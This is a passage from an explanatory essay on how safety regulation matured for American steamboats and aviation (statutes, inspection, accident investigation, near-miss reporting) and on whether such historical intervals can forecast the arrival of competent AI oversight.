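# How safety institutions matured in high-hazard industries, and what their pace can predict about AI governance

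## What is being compared, and the forecast drawn from it

A high-hazard industry is one in which a single failure can kill many people or do comparable damage. Aviation, nuclear power, and oil and gas are the usual examples, and *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) adds medicine and defence. These industries acquired their protections in different orders and at different speeds. Americans had been flying aeroplanes for more than twenty years before Congress passed a federal aviation safety law in 1926, and an independent crash investigator followed decades later. Nuclear power, by contrast, was under the control of a federal agency before the first commercial reactor produced electricity.

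An industry's safety regime is all the public and private rules, bodies and practices that keep its risks down. A safety regime matures as it gains authority, competence, independence and a measurable effect on harm.

People now study the history of safety institutions for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons from the nuclear case alone. Most writing of this kind is about institutional design, such as whether AI needs an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Other people look at how long older industries took to get competent, independent oversight and project a similar wait for AI.

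### The five jobs of a safety regime

The five separate jobs in a safety regime are making rules, licensing, testing, investigating accidents, and sharing lessons within the industry. An ordinary commercial flight, such as one from Chicago to London on an American airline, depends on all five.

Long before anyone boards, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has written rules on how manufacturers must build the aircraft, how the airline must maintain it and how long the pilots may work without rest. The FAA is a regulator, a public body with legal power to set safety rules, license, inspect and punish. Because this flight crosses borders, it is also subject to standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, which member states write into their own law.

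The FAA also issues the certificates required for an aircraft's design, each individual aircraft, the airline and each pilot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a manufacturer needs a special FAA certificate even to flight-test a new aircraft. Similarly, a company needs permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds or operates a test reactor.

Testing provides the evidence for those permissions. Engineers load the wings of a new airliner to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. The manufacturer must also show that a full cabin can be evacuated within 90 seconds with half the exits out of use. It runs most of these tests itself, and the FAA checks the work. Some other industries leave the testing to an evaluation body, which is an organisation that tests or audits products or firms it does not own. Such a body may have no legal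 power, and most AI evaluators today have none.

Test results alone rarely show that a system is safe. In nuclear licensing, the operator has to assemble them into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* describes how the operator sorts the plant's components by their importance to safety and analyses the design against the regulator's requirements. This gives the operator and the regulator something specific to debate.

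When a plane crashes on American soil, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the cause. The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which matters because the FAA may have approved the part that broke. The NTSB cannot write rules or fine anyone, but it publishes a probable cause and recommendations. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports an argument by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis that the European Union should borrow two features of this system for incident reports under the AI Act, its main law on AI. He proposes keeping incident reporting separate from liability, so that people have less reason to stay silent, and having an independent authority investigate.

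Nearly all flights end without an accident, but they still produce safety information. A crew lines up with the wrong runway and corrects in time, or an aircraft's recorder logs an approach that was too steep. In the United States, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme pools such data, so an event that one airline has seen twice can show up as a pattern across the industry. European law goes further and makes some reports compulsory. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites that law as a model of information exchange between organisations and authorities. Companies also do much of this work among themselves, and *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes industry consortia as key to better safety in both aviation and nuclear power. But the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make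 AI safer?* (2022) notes that many of aviation's safety innovations came in response to catastrophic accidents.

Different bodies can do the five jobs, and the jobs can mature at different speeds. An industry might have strict licences but no independent investigator, or excellent testers whose findings nobody has to act on. So a forecast that "oversight" will arrive in some year is vague unless the forecaster specifies which job.

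### Frontier AI and the evaluation of models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of such a model, or of the organisation that runs it. Testers may set the model a task, such as finding a weakness in a piece of software, and score the result. They may also try to talk it into helping with something its developer has forbidden. Some testers work for AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The British and American institutes are now called the AI Security Institute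 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the two institutes' tests before release have found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These tests are roughly equivalent to an aircraft's flight test, except that developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it afterwards, so a conclusion that was accurate on the day can mislead within days or weeks.

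A forecast of when AI oversight will become competent is useful partly because present arrangements are weak. Testers who need more than the public product usually depend on individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They also report that many experts expect frontier systems to exceed human performance across most tasks within the coming years. If competent oversight comes before then, a regulator has some chance of stopping a dangerous model, as the FAA would stop a dangerous wing. If it comes long afterwards, governments, companies and insurers have to plan for the period without it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting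 access to dangerous capabilities delays their spread by a few months at most, because freely available models are close behind the frontier. They prefer that governments invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and they concede that the American government has so far done little of this. How quickly a government can learn a new safety job therefore matters even to people who oppose emergency measures.

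### The forecasting argument

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Observers can measure the maturity of a safety regime.
2. Past high-hazard industries matured at a roughly regular pace.
3. The conditions that set that pace also hold for AI.

Therefore AI oversight will mature on a similar schedule.

A forecaster picks a starting event and a milestone, meaning a datable step in maturation such as the first safety statute. The time between the two is the interval. The forecaster then collects intervals from past cases taken as comparable, called the reference class, and adds a typical interval to AI's own starting date. American aviation can serve as a single-case example. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, and the Air Commerce Act became law in May 1926, a little over 22 years later. Adding that interval to November 2022, when the chatbot ChatGPT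 was released, gives a forecast of 2045 for AI's first safety statute. Britain passed its Air Navigation Act in 1920, and using the British interval instead gives a date around the end of 2039.

Both dates already look odd, since the European Union has an AI statute. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, an essay on how quickly governments respond to AI, counts 373 days from ChatGPT's release to the EU's law, measured to the political deal of December 2023 rather than to the later date when the law took effect. But the European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the count understates how long the law took to make. Italy was faster, at around 120 days, because its data protection authority could use privacy powers it already had. Passing a statute or issuing an order like Italy's also falls far short of establishing a competent regulator.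 AI got its first statute early, but it may not yet have independent accident investigators.

The argument therefore has to begin with how to measure maturity. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* finds no agreed definition of adequate AI governance, and the indexes it surveys mostly count laws, strategies and other activity. Until forecasters agree on what maturity means, they can accept all the same historical dates and still disagree about whether AI is ahead or behind.

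*Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from June 2013, is an early attempt to put numbers on the historical claim of a regular pace. The notes define regulatory lag as the time between a technology becoming feasible and government reacting with rules. They estimate a lag of roughly 30 years for computer hacking, counting from the people who manipulated telephone networks in the 1960s, through the American computer-crime laws of the mid-1980s, to the first serious federal crackdown in about 1990. They give more than 5 years for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, and more than 6 for self-driving cars. These two cases are censored, meaning that the milestone had not been reached when observation ended, so the figures are minimums. This is slight evidence for a regular pace, and none of the three is a high-hazard industry with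 a long record, like aviation. The notes also measure the arrival of rules, which is an easier milestone to reach than competence.

A forecaster must also choose which cases belong in the reference class. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that the right match depends on the kind of AI. The nuclear model may fit a system that is dangerous, expensive to build and tied to physical assets that inspectors can monitor, while the internet may be the better guide for AI with minimal risks. A forecaster who uses the nuclear case is likely to arrive at a different schedule from one who uses the internet, even if neither makes an arithmetic error.

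Applying the pace of older industries to AI also requires the causes of that pace to be present in AI. Possible causes include how fast the technology changes and how easily people can trace an accident to its source. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls the comparison with aviation imperfect because AI capabilities change quickly and experts agree less about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. Hatz defends nuclear comparisons against critics who find the two domains too different. She argues that many lessons survive the differences, and that it is useful to discover that a policy which worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. That defence works for lessons about design but much less well for a schedule, because the number of years aviation took can inform a forecast for AI only if the same causes are at work.

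If one of the premises fails, the forecast loses its support, but that doesn't mean AI oversight will come earlier or later than predicted. Even if all three hold, whether oversight comes soon enough depends on when the danger arrives. An interval of twenty years is alarming to someone who expects superhuman systems by the end of the decade, but it may look comfortable to someone who thinks AI will take decades to spread through the economy.

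### Four conclusions from one history

People therefore read the same events in opposite ways. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 9 per cent at the day's lowest point, and many observers partly blamed high-frequency trading. Slightly over a month later, the American securities regulator published new rules for halting trades. *Regulatory lags for New Technology* records those rules but still lists high-frequency trading as a case of slow response, because the early rules did little and Congress had passed no law. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses the same crash as a good example of regulators acting when a new automated danger appears.

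Four conclusions about AI are in circulation:

- Oversight will come too late, perhaps by decades, since governments took about 30 years to get to grips with hacking and, by the reckoning of *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, an AI takeoff could run its course over half a decade or more without meaningful political control.
- AI is ahead of precedent, because governments in most dangerous industries waited for a disaster before they regulated effectively, whereas *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* finds that AI rules have multiplied without one.
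- No valid comparison exists, a view that draws support from the claim in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that profoundly novel AI systems would need qualitatively different governance from the technology waves of the past half-century.
- Ordinary gradual adaptation will suffice, either because AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or because judges can fit existing law to new technology case by case, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) maintains.

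## What it means for a safety institution to mature

The first premise of the forecasting argument is that observers can measure maturity. This is hard because an institution can have some parts of maturity without the others. For example, an agency may have the power to shut down a plant but have nobody on its staff who understands the plant.

American steamboats are a good test case because Congress passed three safety laws for them over 33 years, and economists have reconstructed the accident rate for part of that period. People complained most about the danger of the boiler, a closed iron vessel that could burst and scald or drown everyone nearby.

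### Four dimensions

**Legal authority** is the power to stop or punish an operator. An observer can check for it by looking for a law in force that lets some body refuse permission or impose a penalty. The federal Act of 1838 passes this check because a steamboat needed an inspector's certificate before it could carry passengers. But the Act provided little else. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, point out that it gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler and no income beyond a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Even a careful visual inspection was nearly useless without a pressure test.

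**Technical competence** is the ability to tell a dangerous system from a safe one. The indicator is whether a body's tests and explanations hold up when other experts check them. In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people, and the Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers burst. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry, disproved a popular theory that water inside the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. But the Institute could not make anyone use these findings, and it published them only in its own journal and in 500 separate copies. Confusion about the causes was still common a decade later. The Institute had competence and independence from the boat owners, but it lacked power and did not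 get quick results.

**Independence** means that the people who judge safety don't depend on the people they judge. An observer can check who appoints, pays and can dismiss the inspectors, and whether the inspectors have money in the industry. Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* describes an 1817 inquiry by Philadelphia's City Council as the first investigation of a steamboat explosion. The council was outside the steamboat business, but no regulation followed, and the Franklin Institute's experiments were more than a decade away.

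Independence can also make competent inspectors harder to find. The 1838 Act barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from inspecting them. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an article on lessons for AI regulation, this rule left few qualified candidates, because people who understood steamboats had good reason to invest in them.

**Effect on harm** means that the safety regime reduced accidents or deaths. The indicator is harm per unit of use, compared with what the earlier trend would have produced. On the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries), this rate fell before there was any federal regulator. Langlois and colleagues estimate that steamboat explosions fell from 0.080 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.022 in 1837. They give much of the credit to small improvements that boilermakers, shipbuilders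 and engineers made year after year. Private practice is part of a safety regime, so this decline counts as an effect on harm, but it isn't evidence that a public institution had matured.

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, divides measures of regulation into activities, behaviour and outcomes. For steamboats, prosecutions are an activity. The Waterways Journal counts only 18 in ten years under the manslaughter section of the 1838 Act, with nine convictions. Behaviour is what the crews did, such as keeping enough water in the boiler at the dock or tampering with the safety valve to win a race. Outcomes are explosions and deaths.

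Coglianese argues that the best indicators are nearly always those that measure the problem the rule was meant to solve. This is a useful warning against counting laws and inspections instead. But we can't tell from an outcome alone what caused it. If explosions fall while crews go on running their boilers dry, the cause may be better iron rather than inspections. Measures of behaviour help to identify the cause, but they are often the hardest for a historian to find.

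### Do organisations mature in stages?

A forecast that assumes safety institutions mature at a regular pace is easier to believe if they pass through the same stages in the same order. The best-known stage models describe companies rather than regulators.

Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, sorted organisations by how they handle bad news. In a "pathological" organisation, people hide it and punish whoever brings it. In a "bureaucratic" one, it goes through official channels and may get stuck there. In a "generative" one, people look for it and act on it. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who worked with the oil industry, extended this to five levels: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. A reactive company acts after an accident, while a calculative one has safety systems and collects plenty of data. Mark Fleming, writing for Britain's Health and Safety Executive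 in 2000, borrowed the idea of maturity levels from software engineering and named five: emerging, managing, involving, cooperating and continually improving.

The evidence for the stages is weaker than their popularity suggests. Hudson and his colleagues filled in the description of each stage by interviewing experienced oil and gas executives. The interviews are decent evidence that people in the industry recognise the stages, but they don't show that companies go through them in order or that companies at later stages have fewer accidents. To test either claim, researchers would have to follow the same companies for years and compare their scores with their accident records.

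Fleming offered his version to illustrate the idea rather than as a diagnostic tool, and he restricted it to firms that already complied with the law and had an adequate safety management system. It therefore doesn't cover an industry still waiting for its first safety law. None of the three models has a timetable, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how many years a stage will last. Their questions are more useful. Asking what happens to bad news, for example, is a good way to study behaviour in Coglianese's sense.

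### Three steamboat Acts

Robert Fulton's *Clermont*, the first commercially successful American steamboat, steamed from New York to Albany in 1807. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law 31 years later. The Act of 1838 required inspectors to make sure that hulls were sound and boilers were safe, and it required owners to carry "suitable" lifeboats, but it defined none of these terms. Local judges appointed the inspectors, so standards varied by region.

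The Act of August 1852 replaced much of this with numbers. The U.S. Congress limited a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, with plates a quarter of an inch thick, to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors had to test each such boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working limit. Water is much safer than steam for this test because a boiler that fails leaks instead of exploding. Each listed district had one inspector who knew hulls and another who knew boilers. Passenger steamers of more than 1,500 tons had to carry six lifeboats, and there had to be a life preserver or float for every passenger. The Act also introduced licences for engineers and pilots.

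But nine supervising inspectors each ran a district, with nobody clearly in charge overall, and a Treasury agent complained in 1855 of "a body with nine heads". The Act's stricter rules also covered only vessels that carried passengers.

In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, and about 1,700 or 1,800 of them died. Voulgaris gives its legal capacity as 376. It had a badly repaired boiler, one lifeboat and 76 life preservers. The 1852 Act let inspectors exempt river steamers from carrying more than one lifeboat, so having only one may have been lawful, but the shortage of life preservers was not. The Act of February 1871 put a supervising inspector general in Washington in charge of all the districts, extended the inspectors' authority to all steam vessels except public ones, and required licences for captains and chief mates.

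### Where to start and stop the clock

These events yield very different intervals, depending on which ones a forecaster picks.

| Milestone | From Fitch's passenger service, 1790 | From the *Clermont*, 1807 | From a disaster linked to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama inspection law, 1826 | 36 years | 19 years | none identified |
| Federal Act of 1838 | 48 years | 31 years | 73 days (*Moselle*) |
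| Federal Act of 1852 | 62 years | 45 years | 33 days (*Henry Clay*) |
| Federal Act of 1871 | 81 years | 64 years | 5 years 10 months (*Sultana*) |

Even the date of "first commercial use" is debatable. John Fitch, an earlier inventor, ran a regular steamboat service in 1790 at half the price of a stagecoach, but it never made a profit. The choice of milestone matters at least as much. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes Alabama's 1826 law as the first state inspection law and says that several western states copied it. These laws applied only to travel within each state and had almost no effect. A forecaster could therefore use 1826 as the end date when measuring the time to a first statute, but not when measuring the time to working oversight.

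Congress passed its first two steamboat safety Acts soon after fatal accidents, which seems to show that government can act quickly. The *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838, killing about 150 people, and the first Act followed 73 days later, on 7 July. The *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson on 28 July 1852, killing at least 70 people, and Congress passed the second Act 33 days later, on 30 August.

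These intervals are short partly because people measure them from the last big disaster before a law, which is usually recent. Earlier disasters had produced no law. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, and the bill that followed failed in the House. The *Helen McGregor* explosion of 1830 led to the Franklin Institute's research and to a bill in 1832, which also failed. The first Act came eight years after that explosion. The Senate had also passed a bill in early 1838, before the *Moselle* disaster, so the 73 days measure only how long Congress took to finish work that was already well advanced.

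The choice of which countries and technologies to study can bias a forecast in a similar way. Bartrip (1980), in *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, examined boilers on land, which also killed many people. The explosions led to government inquiries and repeated demands for action, but not to a system of regular state inspection. Bartrip agrees with a complaint that historians have studied successful reforms and neglected the failures. A forecaster who collects only the laws that passed would omit this case and underestimate the average interval.

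Both starting points have drawbacks. Counting from first use includes years when there was little to regulate. Passengers and crew travelled about 50 million person-miles on the western rivers in 1825 and about 2.8 billion in 1860, so counting from a given level of traffic would produce a shorter period. Counting from a disaster is reasonable for studying how a government reacts to a shock, but a forecaster would still have to predict the disaster and whether it will be the one that leads the legislature to act.

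### Did the Acts make steamboats safer?

John Burke's article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) is the standard history. Burke described a failing, unregulated industry and a Congress that slowly accepted that it had to step in. Langlois and colleagues wrote their paper to dispute his account of the industry. They combined improved lists of explosions with estimates of how far people travelled, so that they could calculate risk rather than only count deaths.

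Their figures imply that boiler explosions killed about 30 people on the western rivers in 1825 and about 111 in 1860. But traffic grew about 55-fold over the same period, so the risk per mile fell by 93 per cent. President Andrew Jackson was describing the number of fatal steamboat accidents, not the risk per mile, when he told Congress in 1833 that they were constantly increasing.

The table below averages their yearly rates. It leaves out 1838 and 1852 because the rules changed during those years.

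| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before federal law | 35 | 272 |
| 1839–1851, under the first Act | 9.4 | 86 |
| 1853–1860, under the second Act | 2.3 | 28 |

The rate was already falling, so later years in the table would look better than earlier ones even if Congress had passed neither law. Langlois and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical method, to estimate the separate contributions of several factors, including the passage of time, the average age of the boats, how crowded they were, and whether the 1852 Act was in force. Their coefficients imply that the Act made the explosion rate about 65 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and the death rate about 83 per cent lower.

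Repeating the analysis as if the law had arrived in 1848 or 1850 made the effect disappear, and using 1854 or 1856 made it weaker. This makes it more likely that something important did change around 1852.

The law may not have been the only cause of the drop in the early 1850s. In the years just before the Act, boat owners began to adopt the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was at the dock. Earlier pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat stopped, which is one reason most explosions happened at or near docks. Around the same time, wrought iron was replacing weaker cast iron in the ends of boilers. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents also issued a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's study and printed 10,000 copies.

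Langlois and colleagues also projected the pre-1852 trend forward. The projected explosion rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but only 1.7 times the actual rate by 1860. If the projection is right, the law mainly brought forward improvements that would have come anyway, which was still worthwhile because people were traveling on the boats in the meantime.

Their conclusion that the 1838 Act never had a significant effect is less well supported. They don't print the model behind it, and their own yearly figures show a sharp drop after the Act passed. Explosions averaged about 23 per billion person-miles from 1833 to 1838, fell to 10 in 1839 and stayed near that level for the next twelve years. The drop may be a coincidence or part of the longer trend. The inspections were so poor that it's hard to see how they could have caused it, but the Act also made owners liable for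 damages and treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

The figures have other limits. The paper is a first draft, and its data cover only boiler explosions, so a fire such as the one on the *Henry Clay* would not appear even if it had happened on a western river. The series also ends in 1860, so it can't show the effect of the Act of 1871. MarineLink's *US Coast Guard Travelling Inspectors' Centenary* credits the 1871 reform with cutting deaths from 700 to 241, but it doesn't give the years it compares or how much people travelled in them.

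Later events are a reason for caution. In June 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum* caught fire in New York, one month after passing a safety inspection, and more than 1,000 people died. Although the inspection service's central office was by then 33 years old, an official letter written after the fire, which the U.S. Coast Guard reproduces, admitted that the head of the service could hardly supervise its local divisions.

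### A scoring scale

The scale below gives each dimension a score from 0 to 3.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | No public body has power over the hazard | A body can inspect, but has no stated standard to enforce or cannot stop operation | A body can refuse permission or punish by a stated standard | One office can do this across the whole industry |
| Technical competence | Nobody can reliably explain the main accidents | Some experts can, but inspectors do not use their knowledge | Inspectors apply written tests based on known causes | Outside checks show that the tests catch most dangerous defects |
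| Independence | Operators judge themselves | An outside body judges, but operators choose it, pay it or control what it sees | Operators do none of these things | The body has also gone against powerful operators and its staff kept their jobs |
| Effect on harm | Harm per unit of use is level or rising | Harm is falling, but no faster than before | Harm falls below its earlier trend after a reform | It stays there for ten years and researchers have ruled out the main rival causes |

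A scorer with no data should write "unknown", not 0. Adding the four numbers together is also a bad idea, because a regime with full legal powers and no competence could get the same total as one with modest amounts of both, although the second would probably protect people better.

On this scale, the 1838 Act scores 1 on every dimension, and the 1852 Act plausibly scores 2 on each. The 1871 Act scores 3 for authority and 2 for both competence and independence, and its effect on harm is unknown.

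Another careful scorer could easily disagree, for example about the independence of the 1852 inspectors. The government now paid for inspections, which supports a score of 2. But an engineer complained in a letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that politicians had replaced some of the best supervising inspectors with men who knew nothing about the business. One scorer might keep the 2 because the complaint concerns independence from politicians rather than from owners. Another might give a 1 because an inspector who can lose his job this way won't stand up to an owner with friends in government.

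Competence is just as debatable. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, studied a fight over the Evans safety guard, a patented device that the Treasury introduced under the 1852 Act. A scorer who trusts the officials would see them as applying science, while one who sides with the working engineers would see inspectors imposing a bad device. Even the inspection service's starting date is disputed. Langlois and colleagues date it to 1852, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* dates it to 1871.

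Scorers can narrow these gaps by writing down their evidence for each score and giving a range when they can't agree. Some gaps will still matter a great deal to a forecast. Suppose the milestone is a score of at least 2 on all four dimensions. If the 1852 Act caused the drop in explosions, steamboats reached the milestone about 45 years after the *Clermont*. If the doctor pump caused it, they had not reached the milestone by 1860, when the data end, and the case is censored at 53 years.

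## Aviation: from the first federal rules to routine learning from near misses

American aviation got its first safety statute because manufacturers and airlines asked for one, unlike steamboats, which came under federal safety rules after boilers had killed hundreds of people. Crashes prompted the creation of several later aviation institutions, which slowly began to study flights on which nobody had died.

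The table below counts from two events. The first scheduled airline, a flying-boat service across Tampa Bay, opened in January 1914 and closed within months. On 23 May 1926, Western Air Express became one of the first American airlines to offer regular passenger flights, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020).

| Milestone | Date | What prompted it | Years from 1914 | Years from May 1926 |
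|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Commerce Act | May 1926 | Pressure from the industry | 12 | 0 |
| Civil Aeronautics Act | June 1938 | A crash that killed a senator, and airlines' money troubles | 24 | 12 |
| Chicago Convention | December 1944 | Expected growth of international flying after the war | 31 | 19 |
| Federal Aviation Act | August 1958 | Mid-air collisions | 45 | 32 |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | April 1967 | Creation of a Department of Transportation | 53 | 41 |
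| NTSB leaves that department | April 1975 | A conflict of interest | 61 | 49 |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | April 1976 | A crash that repeated another airline's near miss | 62 | 50 |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) | 1997 | 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months | 83 | 71 |

Counting from the Wright brothers' first flight instead would add about ten years to each figure in the 1914 column.

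### Rules that the industry wanted

The archivist Charles Downs explains in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* why airlines wanted federal help. The public was sceptical of flying, airlines had no liability insurance, and the country had almost no airports or marked air routes. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry" that wanted government regulation, a claim Downs considers not quite accurate.

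Several earlier bills had failed, and a dispute that followed a military air accident helped to break the deadlock. After a Navy airship crashed in 1925, General Billy Mitchell accused the government of criminal neglect. President Coolidge responded by appointing a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses and reported in just over a month. It proposed a civil aviation bureau in the Department of Commerce, and Congress passed the Act the following spring.

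The department could now license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes. Its new Aeronautics Branch started work quickly, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. An inspector tested the first aircraft on 7 December 1926, and the first regulations came out on 31 December, with a $500 fine for failing to apply for a licence. Steamboat inspectors under the 1838 Act never had written criteria of this kind.

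But the department also had to promote aviation and run the navigation beacons, so it could end up investigating its own equipment. This happened in 1935, when a TWA airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department's investigators put much of the blame on the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids.

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 put civil aviation under a new authority and introduced control of fares and routes, which the airlines wanted as protection from ruinous competition. It also created a separate three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. President Roosevelt abolished that board in 1940 and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules. The United States then had no separate accident investigator until 1967. A forecaster could therefore defend 1938, 1967 or 1975 as the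 date of America's "first independent accident investigator".

### An international convention and a collision

In December 1944, 52 countries signed the Chicago Convention, which led to the International Civil Aviation Organization and its common standards. The convention requires a country to open an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has a serious accident on its territory, and an annex adopted in 1951 describes how to conduct one.

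Many countries still don't complete accident investigation reports as the convention requires. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, found that only 63 per cent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met the requirement (IATA, 2026). The share was 78 per cent in North America and 19 per cent in Africa. Seventy years after governments agreed on the rules, an aviation institution can therefore be mature in one region and barely exist in another.

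On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and all 128 people aboard died. They were outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid each other. Congress paid for more radar and controllers, but in the spring of 1958 two more airliners each collided with a military jet, whose flights civilian controllers did not manage. The Federal Aviation Act followed that August, 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. It created the FAA, then called the Federal Aviation Agency, gave it control of airspace for civil and military flights, and transferred responsibility for writing safety rules to it.

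### How a design gets its certificate

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. The Aeronautics Branch issued the first one to the Buhl Airster, an open biplane with three seats. For a modern airliner, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA settles which rules the design must meet. These are usually the rules in force on the date of application. The FAA writes special conditions for novel features, and a new version of an old aircraft can keep some of the older rules.
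2. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on the evidence for each rule, which may be a test, a calculation or an inspection.
3. The manufacturer carries out the tests and analyses. It has to show that the worse the result of a failure would be, the less likely the failure is. For a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft, the usual target is less than one in a billion flight hours.
4. FAA engineers check the evidence, or manufacturer's employees whom the FAA has authorised check it on the agency's behalf. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft.
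5. The FAA issues the certificate. The company needs separate approval to produce the aircraft, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

If a dangerous defect appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or change every aircraft of that type.

Using authorised employees in step 4 is a compromise. Manufacturers have far more engineers than the FAA and know their own designs better, so their staff add competence. But these employees are somewhat less independent, because they judge the work of the company that pays them.

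### From a crash to a rule

The NTSB opened in April 1967 with 185 staff transferred from the Civil Aeronautics Board, according to State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*. Congress had placed it inside the new Department of Transportation alongside the FAA, whose decisions it had to investigate. In 1974 Congress separated the NTSB from the department because an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from any other federal agency, according to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The change took effect in April 1975.

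After a crash, investigators collect the wreckage and the flight recorders, and the airline, the manufacturer and the unions supply technical experts. The NTSB sends its recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar crash. The FAA has to respond to the recommendations it receives, but it can reject them. If it agrees that a new rule is necessary, it publishes a draft, takes comments, estimates the cost and sets a deadline for airlines to comply.

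Safety improvements can take years to reach aircraft after a crash. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia, and 159 people died. Its warning device measured the distance to the ground directly below, so it gave the crew only seconds of warning about a steep slope ahead. Colombia led the investigation, and in 1996 the NTSB urged the FAA to examine a newer device that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. The FAA issued a rule requiring the newer device in March 2000 and gave airlines until March 2005, more than nine years after the crash, to fit it to existing aircraft.

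The new device then gave pilots so many false alarms that they began to take its warnings less seriously. Analysts made this second correction without a crash to prompt it. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes how they found the problem in voluntary safety data, worked out what set off the false alarms and developed two remedies. Reports of false alarms then fell.

The NTSB could identify a danger but had no legal authority to remove it, so its good recommendations sometimes failed. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the pilots landed the plane. The NTSB recommended changing the door lock and adding vents to the cabin floor. Instead of issuing an order, the FAA left the manufacturer to fix the door through voluntary bulletins. In March 1974 the same kind of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

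The NTSB counts 82 per cent of its more than 12,700 closed recommendations as implemented, a high share for a body that cannot compel anyone to adopt them. But the figure covers all forms of transport and leaves out about 2,800 recommendations that were still open.

### Why people who report near misses get protection

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early in cloud and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that the United pilots reported the incident to a new company programme. United warned its own pilots and notified the FAA, but there was no established way to warn pilots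 at other airlines.

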